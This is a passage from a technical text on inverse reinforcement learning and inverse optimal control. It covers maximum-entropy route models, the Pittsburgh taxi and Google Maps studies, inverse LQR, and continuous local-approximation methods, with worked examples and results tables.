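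For other pairs of roads, the fitted weight implies that 73% of drivers would take the faster road if it saved one minute, and 99% if it saved five. The size of the weight also depends on how randomly drivers choose, because a penalty of 2 per minute at a temperature of 2 would give the same percentages.

### The backward and forward passes

A computer cannot list every route to find $Z(w)$ or the expected totals, so Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming. The backward pass starts at the destination, whose value is 0, and repeatedly computes

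$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + V(s')}$$

where $s'$ is the road that action $a$ leads to. This is a soft Bellman equation, with the maximum in the ordinary equation replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The values give the probability of each turn:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)}$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every value except the first and last. The product is $e^{\text{total reward} - V(\text{start})}$, which is the route's probability in the original formula, and $V(\text{start})$ is the logarithm of $Z$.

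The forward pass begins with all the probability at the start and moves it along the roads:

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Summing $D_t(s)$ over time gives the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying each road's expected visits by its features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature totals used in the gradient.

In a small example network, travel time has a weight of −1 per minute. From the start, a driver can take a direct road to the destination in 12 minutes or reach a junction in 4. From the junction, one road to the destination takes 6 minutes and another takes 7. The backward pass gives the junction a value of $\log(e^{-6} + e^{-7}) = -5.69$, slightly higher than the −6 for its faster road alone, because the driver has two roads to choose from. The start has a value of $\log(e^{-9.69} + e^{-12}) = -9.59$. The forward pass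 then assigns 91% of drivers to the junction and 9% to the direct road, giving an expected travel time of 10.42 minutes.

Earlier probabilistic methods scored each action by the best route that could follow it, so the probability of a turn was proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the value of taking the turn and then driving optimally. In this action-based model, if the turn leads to a junction with two onward roads, only the better road affects the turn's probability.

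| Route | Minutes | Maximum entropy | Action-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, then faster road | 10 | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| Junction, then slower road | 11 | 24.5% | 23.7% |
| Direct road | 12 | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Ziebart and colleagues object to the action-based model because it compares routes only with alternatives at the same turn. If all three routes took the same time, the model would give the direct road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. On the return trip, where all three roads leave from one place, it would give each a third. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

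Giving each of the three routes a third of the drivers is not always more sensible. If the two roads from the junction were the two sides of a small traffic island, few people would regard them as separate routes, and an even split between the two main options would be a better guess. The maximum-entropy model would still send two-thirds of the drivers through the junction, because the map has an extra link there.

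Another difficulty is that loops can make the sum of route weights infinite. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks before leaving a junction, with a reward of $-c$ per lap. Each extra lap doubles the number of possible routes and multiplies the weight of each route by $e^{-c}$. The sum is finite only if $2e^{-c}$ is below 1, which requires $c$ to exceed 0.69. Even at $c = 1$, the driver makes an average of 2.8 laps under the model before leaving. Ziebart and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward weights must give a finite sum, since the demonstrators did reach their destinations, but reward weights tried during training may not.

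### When actions have random outcomes

The 2008 model handles random outcomes approximately. It multiplies each path's $e^{\text{reward}}$ by the probability of the transitions along it and keeps $Z$ constant across random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues say this approximation assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation can go badly wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose a driver must choose between two roads, one of which crosses a drawbridge. The road without the bridge always takes 10 minutes. The bridge road takes 5 minutes if the bridge is down and 25 if it is up, each with probability one half, and the driver can't know which in advance. With a reward weight of −1 per minute, the approximation gives the bridge road a total weight of $\tfrac12 e^{-5} + \tfrac12 e^{-25}$, against $e^{-10}$ for the other road, and so predicts that 98.7% of drivers will take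 the bridge road, even though it averages 15 minutes. The 5-minute outcome dominates the sum, as if drivers could choose to find the bridge down.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to random dynamics, and in 2010 Ziebart and colleagues put it on a firmer footing with causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = E_\pi\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

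This counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, and measures each choice given what the demonstrator knew when making it. The entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the environment, which the demonstrator does not control. Maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching gives

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\Big(r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)$$

The average over next states is now inside the exponential. The bridge has a value of −15 and the safe road −10, so the model predicts that 0.7% of drivers will take the bridge. These are the soft-optimal equations that the results on identification use, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. When each action has a single outcome, the average has one term, so the two versions agree.

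### Fitting the reward by min-max or by likelihood

There are two natural ways to fit a causal-entropy model, and a 2026 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows when they differ. The min-max form chooses the reward that minimises

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda H(\pi) \Big\} - \big(\text{average demonstrated reward}\big)$$

The min-max objective is the gap between the best soft return that the reward allows and the total reward that the demonstrators collected. For any fixed policy, the difference between its soft return and the demonstrators' total is an affine function of the reward. A maximum of affine functions is convex, so the objective is convex in the reward whatever the dynamics.

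The likelihood form chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. Since $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the action's value minus the state's value, adding it up over a trajectory of $T$ steps gives

$$-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = V(s_1) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - E\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

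The first two terms on the right are the min-max loss for a fixed starting state. The last sum measures how much better or worse each next state turned out than the average outcome of the action. This sum is zero when the dynamics are deterministic, so the two forms are the same problem on any finite dataset. When the dynamics are random, the differences average out over unlimited data but not in a finite sample, and the likelihood form is then nonconvex in general.

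Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a two-step example. The agent starts in state $x$. One action leads to state $y$ for certain, and the other leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second step, one action gives a reward of $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, and the other gives no reward. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent took the uncertain action, landed in $y$ and then took the rewarded action. The likelihood losses below come from their paper, and the min-max losses follow from the same set-up.

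| $\theta_x$ | $\theta_y$ | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The middle row is exactly halfway between the other two, but its likelihood loss is higher than either of theirs. A learner that starts on one side of this hump may never find a better solution on the other side, whereas the min-max loss has no such hump.

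The min-max form is convex, but it counts lucky outcomes as part of what the demonstrator achieved. The likelihood form evaluates each action given the state in which the agent took it, so it can use the data more efficiently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can combine convexity with this efficiency under random dynamics. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues suggested fitting the model to the recorded totals, running the resulting policy in the known dynamics to get less noisy totals, and repeating, but this procedure is not convex either.

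The action-based model's loss is not convex, even when dynamics are deterministic. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, split this loss into two parts. The first is the perceptron's loss, the cost of the demonstrated route minus the cost of the best route, and it is convex. The second adds between 0 and $\log n$ for each decision, where $n$ is the number of options. They call the total "almost-convex", and in their experiments the starting point made little difference. But the bound on the second part is weak for long routes. With 100 decisions and three options at each, the second part can reach about 110, which is the loss of a model that chooses at random.

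### The same formulas from unseen payoffs

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation two decades before the taxi study, by modeling influences on choice that the analyst cannot see. In Rust's 1987 model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the reward for action $a$ is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, and only the demonstrator sees the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ before choosing.

Suppose the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, and are independent across actions. The expected value of the best option then has a closed form:

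$$E\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

This is the soft value, with $\sigma$ in place of the temperature, and the choice probabilities are those of the soft-optimal policy.

In the two-road example, $\sigma$ is one minute, and each shock has a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes. The 12% who take the slower road are people for whom it had some advantage that day worth more than two minutes, perhaps because it passed a shop they wanted to visit. Under these assumptions, the average shock for a chosen action is $-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is 2.1 minutes for drivers on the slower road and 0.13 for those on the faster one. The average over all drivers is 0.37 minutes, which equals the entropy of the choice. The bonus that IRL researchers add for varied behaviour is, in the economic model, the average benefit from things the analyst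 cannot see.

The model also assumes that shocks are independent over time. Once the analyst knows the current state, earlier shocks do not help predict the current one, and shocks affect the next state only through the action. The analyst can therefore plan over the observed states alone, and the probability of a whole record is a product of one factor per step. If shocks persisted, each past choice would carry information about the next one, and the analyst would have to average over every history of hidden shocks that could have produced the record. Rawat and Rust describe methods that allow persistent shocks as computationally burdensome. The extreme-value distribution is also a convenience, since normally distributed shocks have no such closed forms.

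The assumption that shocks are independent across trips can be badly wrong for drivers. An 88–12 split could arise because every driver takes the slower road on 12% of days, or because 12% of drivers always take it out of dislike for the motorway. The fitted cost is 1 per minute in both cases, but the chance that a randomly chosen driver takes the slower road twice in a row is 1.4% in the first and 12% in the second. An analyst who pools all the trips and assumes independence would predict 1.4% in both.

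### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the sparse GPS points to roads with a statistical filter and split the data at long stops into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and tested on 7,403.

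The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. All drivers shared one set of weights. To save time and limit loops, the researchers restricted training to a set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

Every model received the origin and destination of each test trip and predicted a route. The simplest baseline had no learned weights and chose the fastest route given the speed of each road.

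| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. Its predicted routes shared about 6 percentage points more of their distance with drivers' actual routes than the fastest-route baseline did, but only 1 point more than routes predicted from the action-based model's costs. Most of the gain in predicting a single route therefore came from learning the costs with some probabilistic model. The maximum-entropy model differed more clearly from the action-based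 model in the probabilities it assigned. Its average log-probability was 1.06 higher, so it typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times as much probability.

We can also use these probabilities to infer where a driver is going. For each possible destination, the probability of the route so far is $e^{\text{reward so far} + V(\text{current position}) - V(\text{start})}$, with values computed for that destination. Suppose two destinations are equally likely at the start and both 10 minutes away. After 5 minutes of driving, one is 5 minutes away and the other is 8. If the reward is −1 per minute and we approximate the soft values by the negative of the shortest travel times, the first destination is now about 20 times as likely as the second.

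### Google Maps

The largest application so far is to driving directions. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips on a worldwide network of about 200 million states. Their best reward model had 360 million parameters, and training the final version took 1.4 GPU-years. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of these people were presumably following routes it had suggested.

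Barnes and colleagues' headline figure is a 16% relative improvement in predicting drivers' routes. Worldwide, IRL raised the share of car trips predicted correctly from 42.8% to 49.6%. A prediction counts as correct only if the highest-reward route from origin to destination matches the driver's whole route exactly. A car trip in their data averages about 100 road segments, and one different segment makes the prediction wrong. The baseline used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

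The abstract gives the range as 16% to 24% "at a global scale", but the 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which there were no worldwide data. It comes from nine test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Both figures measure agreement with the routes people took, not whether anyone arrived sooner or whether users preferred the new directions.

Maximum-entropy planning was accurate but slow, while Maximum Margin Planning needed only a fast shortest-path search. Barnes and colleagues combined them in an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). From each point on the demonstrated route, RHIP assumes soft-optimal choices for the next $H$ decisions and the best route after that. With $H = 0$ it becomes Maximum Margin Planning (apart from the margin), with $H = 1$ the action-based model, and with unlimited $H$ the maximum-entropy model. In the small network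 above, RHIP with $H = 1$ predicts that 88% of drivers go to the junction. With $H = 2$ it also accounts for the choice at the junction and predicts 91%, the same as the maximum-entropy model.

A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than the original maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare alternatives carefully nearby and approximate the rest of the journey. The accuracy gain is too small to say much about how people plan, as the percentages of exact matches for car trips in the nine cities show:

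| Algorithm | Linear reward | One parameter per road link | Neural network plus link parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Margin Planning (LEARCH version) | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Action-based | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7 in these cities. RHIP's lead over the maximum-entropy method was 0.23 percentage points (p = 0.051), and its lead for two-wheelers had a p-value of 0.122. Neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The type of reward mattered much more, and most of the improvement came from giving every link in the road network its own parameter.

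The link parameters partly correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The learner gave that link a large positive correction, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. Such corrections improve directions, but they do not show what drivers value, and they cannot help with a road that nobody in the driving data has used.

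The original backward pass starts by assuming that no place except the destination has a route there. Information then spreads by one link per sweep, so a distant origin needs many sweeps. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the value of the best route from each place, which a shortest-path search finds quickly. In the small network, this gives an initial value of −10, close to the final value of −9.59. The change made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

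They explain it by writing $z(s) = e^{V(s)}$, which turns each sweep into multiplication by a fixed matrix. Repeating the multiplication is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector, and it takes fewer steps from a closer starting point. The matrix also determines whether loops make the training loss infinite. The loss is finite when the largest eigenvalue of the part of the matrix that excludes the destination is below 1, and infinite when it is above 1. For the loss to stay finite, the weight of longer routes must shrink faster than their number grows. The maximum-entropy method's loss spiked when rewards came close to zero, and the researchers controlled this with careful initialisation, learning rates and stopping rules. RHIP with a finite horizon avoids the problem because it never sums over endless loops.

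**Compressing the graph.** The computer stores the network as a table with one row per place and one column per exit, so one junction with many exits makes every row longer. Barnes and colleagues split such junctions, so a junction with five exits becomes two junctions with three exits each, and one of the first junction's exits leads to the second. They also merged any place with a single exit into the next, since nobody makes a choice there. Merging adds the features together, which is exact for linear rewards and approximate for neural networks. In their test region, the two steps cut the number of places from 124,402 to 84,944 and the table's width from 4.9 to 3.0. Training ran 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

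They also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Models did worse outside their own region, which suggests that drivers' preferences vary by region, although regional differences in the map data could also explain the drop.

### Why road networks suit these methods

A given turn always leads to the same road, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The likelihood and min-max forms are therefore equivalent, and the fit is convex for linear rewards. Most states have only two or three exits, so each sweep takes little compute even with 200 million states. A route's reward is the sum of its segments' rewards, so an exact shortest-path search can solve the forward problem of finding the best route.

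The record of a trip also shows where the driver was going, so the learner only has to infer how the driver traded off time, distance and the kind of road. One reward function serves every destination, while a policy would need separate choices for each. Barnes and colleagues rule out a policy because the app would have to evaluate it at every step of every requested route. With a reward function, they compute and store the cost of each link once, then use a fast search to find routes.

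Reward ambiguity causes few problems here because potential shaping cannot change which route the app recommends between two given points, even after a road closes.

Even this large dataset gives an incomplete picture of the conditions drivers faced. Drivers can see today's traffic jam, but Barnes and colleagues used travel times predicted from past traffic. A driver who leaves the usual road to avoid a queue would therefore appear to like side streets.

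A road map also leaves out most of what driving involves, such as steering around a parked van. Adding speed, lane position and the movements of other vehicles to the state would soon make exact planning impossible. Ratliff and colleagues therefore planned only over a simplified map and used the other influences as features that affect the immediate choice, as in behavioural cloning. The planner scores each turn by its long-term consequences, and the added features account for obstacles in the road.

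## Continuous control: quadratic costs and local approximations

A robot arm moves through a continuum of angles and velocities, unlike a road network, which has a finite list of places and turns. An arm with eight joints has 16 state variables (an angle and a velocity for each joint), so a grid with ten points per variable would have $10^{16}$ states. The joint torques need a grid too, and if it is coarse, the planner can't reproduce smooth movements even with the right reward.

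When the dynamics are smooth, a small change in one torque changes the rest of the movement slightly, and derivatives predict by how much. A learner can use these derivatives to check whether a demonstration is better than nearby movements, without working out the best action in every other state. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, first and second derivatives describe the problem exactly.

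### When is a linear controller optimal?

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a given controller and looked for all the costs that would make it optimal. He assumed fixed linear dynamics, a fixed linear control law, measurable states, a quadratic cost with constant coefficients and a single control. The corresponding forward problem is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). In discrete time it has the form

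$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big)$$

The vector $x$ contains the deviations from a desired state, and $u$ contains the controls. The matrix $Q$ sets the cost of deviations and may not be negative in any direction, while $R$ sets the cost of effort and must be positive in every direction. Under standard conditions, the lowest achievable cost from $x$ is $x^\top P x$, where $P$ solves the Riccati equation:

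$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

The optimal control is $u = -Kx$, with gain $K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$. The gain again follows from the Bellman equation, but here the single matrix $P$ gives the value of infinitely many states.

In the simplest case, the next state equals the current state plus the control, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. Let the control cost weight be 1 and the unknown state cost weight be $q$. The Riccati equation reduces to $q = p^2/(1+p)$, and the gain is $k = p/(1+p)$. Eliminating $p$ gives the state cost directly from the observed gain:

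$$q = \frac{k^2}{1-k}$$

| Gain $k$ | Next state, starting from 1 | Implied state cost weight $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −7.2 |

A gain of 1.2 is stable, since the deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, but no non-negative state cost makes it optimal. Starting from 1, this controller applies a control of magnitude 1.2 to reach −0.2. A control of magnitude 0.8 would reach 0.2, which is just as far from zero and has the same future cost. The controller therefore uses more control effort than necessary at every step.

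Only the ratio of the state cost to the control cost can be recovered. Costs of 5 and 10 give the same gain, 0.5, as costs of 0.5 and 1. The ratio can also be hard to estimate. With the control cost fixed at 1, a gain of 0.95 implies a state cost of 18, more than twice the cost implied by a gain of 0.9, although the two controllers behave almost identically.

Some observers allow the cost to include a cross term that multiplies the state by the control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the gain of 1.2, the cost $(u + 1.2x)^2$ works, since it is zero exactly when $u = -1.2x$. But this cost only penalises departures from the observed controller, so, like the log-policy reward, it provides no more information than a copy of the behaviour.

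The overshoot arises because the controller holds each control for a whole step. In continuous time, with $\dot x = u$, the deviation never crosses zero, and every positive gain $k$ is optimal for the state cost $q = k^2$. A gain of 1.2 implies a state cost of 1.44. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives an optimality criterion for discrete-time systems with one control and discusses how these differ from continuous-time systems.

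Some stable controllers fail in continuous time too. With a single control, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost without a cross term if

$$\big|1 + K(i\omega I - A)^{-1}B\big| \ge 1 \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which feedback shrinks a steady oscillation added to the control. Kalman's condition therefore requires that the feedback never amplify such a disturbance. Suppose $\dot x = x + u$, so the state drifts away from zero without control. The controller $u = -1.5x$ stabilises it, but a constant push of 1 added to the control moves the state to 2, where the feedback contributes −3. The total control is then −2, twice the size of the push, so the controller fails the condition. Stabilising this system with the least control effort takes a gain of 2, and a positive state cost can only raise that gain.

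### Recovering a cost in several dimensions

With several states and controls, the Riccati equation is awkward to invert directly. But if the gain is known, the unknown matrices satisfy two simpler equations. Write $A_K = A - BK$ for the dynamics under the observed controller. Then

$$RK = B^\top P A_K, \qquad P = Q + K^\top R K + A_K^\top P A_K$$

The first equation means that no small change in the control lowers the cost. The second makes $x^\top P x$ the cost of following the observed controller. Both are linear in $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Requiring $P$ and $Q$ to be non-negative and $R$ to be positive adds linear matrix inequalities, which are constraints on matrices whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The equations and inequalities form a convex problem, so a standard solver can find suitable costs or show that none exist. Fixing the scale of $R$ excludes the solution in which every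 cost is zero. In the scalar example with a gain of 1.2, the first equation gives $1.2r = -0.2p$, so $p$ is negative whenever $r$ is positive.

*Solutions to the Inverse LQR Problem with Application to Biological Systems Analysis* (2015) uses linear matrix inequalities in both continuous and discrete time, aiming to infer the goals of biological movement. But recorded movements rarely fit a linear controller exactly. For people standing up from a chair, *Characterizing the limits of human stability during motion* instead chooses $Q$ and $R$ to minimise the squared difference between the LQR controls and the recorded ones.

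More dimensions also bring back the ambiguity of potential shaping. Consider a cart with position $y$ and velocity $v$, where the control $u$ sets its acceleration in continuous time. Let the cost rate be $a y^2 + b v^2 + 2c\,yv + u^2$, and suppose the observed controller is $u = -y - 2v$. Solving the Riccati equation gives $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, but $c$ can have any value between −1.41 and 1.41. The controller doesn't determine $c$ because $2yv$ is the rate at which $y^2$ changes, which makes it a shaping term.

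This ambiguity is harmless if the cart becomes heavier or the track rougher, because velocity is still the rate of change of position. It could matter if the track started to move. An observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that $Q$ is diagonal, which sets $c$ to zero. The controller $u = -y - v$ also brings the cart to rest, but it oscillates too much to be optimal for any valid cost of this form, since it would require $b = -1$.

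*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives a general limit for a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies only the first control, then plans again. With $n$ states and $m$ controls, a linear policy has $mn$ gains, so it can identify at most $mn$ cost parameters after the scale has been fixed. The cart has two states and one control, which matches the two weights recovered above. With ten states and one control, $Q$ has 55 independent entries, but the policy can identify at most ten parameters. If the cost also has linear terms, the policy has a constant offset as well, and the limit rises to $m(n+1)$.

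Predicting actions is easier than recovering the cost. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed actions also give the same action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states. For two observed states, this is the line through them. For the cart, three states not on one line determine the action everywhere, even if $c$ remains unknown. The result requires exact observations and the same dynamics and planning horizon. If $Q$ and $R$ are known and only the linear terms are missing, a single exact observation provides all the available information.

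Observing a controller with a fixed end time can reveal more, because its gain changes over time. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the full history of these gains to reconstruct the control, state and final costs, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique answer. Earlier work mostly assumed that the control cost was known.

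Other recent methods find only an equivalent cost. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses recorded trajectories in a semidefinite programme (a convex problem with matrix inequalities) to find a state cost and a stabilising controller that reproduce the behaviour. One of its settings requires a cross term. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) considers systems with sudden random shocks. In its simulated two-state example, the learned costs produce the target controller's gains, though their weights may differ from the true ones.

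### Approximating the reward near each demonstration

Most robots and vehicles have nonlinear dynamics, and their rewards may not be quadratic. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) use a quadratic approximation only near each demonstration. They begin with the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a control sequence $u$ is proportional to $e^{r(u)}$, where $r(u)$ is its total reward. With continuous controls, computing that probability exactly would require integrating over every possible sequence.

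Their approximation replaces the reward of a nearby sequence $\tilde u$ with a second-order expansion:

$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u-u)^\top g + \tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^\top H(\tilde u-u)$$

Here $g$ contains the slopes of the total reward with respect to the demonstrated controls, and $H$ contains its curvatures. The exponential of this expression is a Gaussian curve, so the integral has a closed form. With $d$ control values in the sequence, the approximate log-likelihood is

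$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Near a peak, all the curvatures are negative, so the first term is zero if the slope is zero and negative otherwise. The second term increases as the peak becomes sharper. Learning therefore favors a reward with a sharp peak close to the demonstration.

Suppose a driver chooses a distance $u$ from the lane centre, and the reward is $-\tfrac{w}{2}u^2$ with unknown $w$. The slope is $-wu$ and the curvature is $-w$, so the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12 wu^2 + \tfrac12\log w$ plus a constant. Its maximum is at $w = 1/u^2$, or one over the average squared distance with several demonstrations. A driver who is typically 0.1 metres off centre gets a weight of 100, and one who is typically 0.5 metres off gets 4. With the temperature fixed at 1, the spread of the behaviour determines the scale of the reward,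 which cannot be recovered from the behaviour of an exact LQR controller.

Levine and Koltun's method requires only that small changes would not improve a demonstration. For instance, a driver might take every bend well but choose a slow route. A method that assumes global optimality has to find a reward that makes the slow route optimal too, while theirs learns only from how the driver took the bends. The disadvantage is that it ignores the useful information in the choice of route when the driver did choose the best one.

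Computing the likelihood directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of control values. Levine and Koltun also linearise the dynamics along the demonstration, which makes the time proportional to the number of steps. The same algorithm follows from the LQR equations when the matrices differ at each step. In their tests, the linearised and full versions gave similar results.

The likelihood is undefined when a demonstration lies in a valley of the reward, which can easily happen with the initial weights. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that has no slope but curves downwards in every direction. They double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, then gradually reduce it to zero during training.

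The first experiments used simulated movement on a plane, where the reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits. The learner received between 4 and 64 demonstrations. With either linear or Gaussian-process rewards, the method approached the correct policy even when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. The grid-based maximum-entropy method did not, because it assumed global optimality and had discretisation error.

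In a further test on simulated robot arms with two to eight links (4 to 16 state variables), the quality of the learned rewards did not deteriorate appreciably as links were added. The grid-based maximum-entropy method was intractable with more than two links. When the features gave only the position of the arm's tip, the linear version failed but the Gaussian-process version succeeded.

The last experiment used sixteen 13-second demonstrations by people in a driving simulator with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. Levine and Koltun learned rewards for three kinds of driver: an aggressive one who cut in front of others, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear, and a tailgater. They compared the resulting driving with human demonstrations held out of training. The times measure how long a car was driven within two car lengths of another, presumably summed over several runs or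 cars.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time behind (s) | Time in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned aggressive and evasive drivers closely matched the human's speeds, but the learned tailgater drove 15% slower than the human. The learned evasive driver also spent 60% longer close behind other cars. The styles are recognisable, but Levine and Koltun are generous in describing the statistics as closely matching. As in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, there was no true reward to compare with the learned one.

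The method needs differentiable features, so a penalty that appears suddenly at the edge of the road is a poor fit. It also assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed time horizon. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) also assumes known, deterministic dynamics, but it uses derivatives to guide the sampling of whole trajectories instead of using a quadratic approximation. The paper tests this approach on driving by one or several vehicles.

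### Control problems with a linear Bellman equation

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoid the forward problem by changing how actions work. Left alone, the system moves from state $x$ to $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x)$, called the passive dynamics. Instead of choosing from a list of actions, the controller chooses new transition probabilities $\pi(x' \mid x)$. It pays a state cost $q(x)$ plus a control cost that increases as these probabilities depart from the passive ones:

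$$q(x) + \sum_{x'} \pi(x' \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)}$$

Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from $x$, and define $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$. For a task that ends on reaching a goal, the optimal transitions and the Bellman equation are

$$\pi^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\,z(x')}{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,z(y)}, \qquad z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\,z(x')$$

The Bellman equation is linear in $z$, which makes the forward problem easier. The inverse problem benefits even more, because the observed transitions depend on the values alone. For recorded transitions from $x_n$ to $x'_n$, the learner minimises

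$$\sum_n v(x'_n) + \sum_n \log \sum_y p(y \mid x_n)\,e^{-v(y)}$$

This is convex in $v$ because the first sum is linear and each term in the second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The learner finds the values without solving a planning problem, then calculates the costs from the Bellman equation.

Suppose the passive dynamics either keep a system in state A or move it to a goal, each with probability 0.5, and the demonstrator moves from A to the goal on 75% of steps. The passive probabilities are equal, so the demonstrator's 3 to 1 ratio means $z$ is three times as large at the goal as in A. Setting the goal's value to zero gives $z(A) = 1/3$ and $v(A) = \log 3 = 1.10$. The sum in the Bellman equation is $0.5 \times 1/3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2/3$, so $e^{-q(A)} = 1/2$ and the cost of a step in A is 0.69.

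The answer is unique because the model fixes the control cost in advance and lets the remaining cost depend only on the state. These are strong assumptions, like those that removed the ambiguity for soft-optimal demonstrators. Another key restriction, identified in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), is that noise and controls must act in the same subspace. If wind can push a vehicle directly sideways but steering can only turn it, the model doesn't apply exactly.

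Dvijotham and Todorov tested their value-based algorithm, OptV, on grids with ordinary actions, which they approximated using their model. The learned policy cost 6% more than the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% more on the largest. Maximum-entropy IRL gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that the maximum-entropy model corresponds to passive dynamics in which every next state is equally likely.

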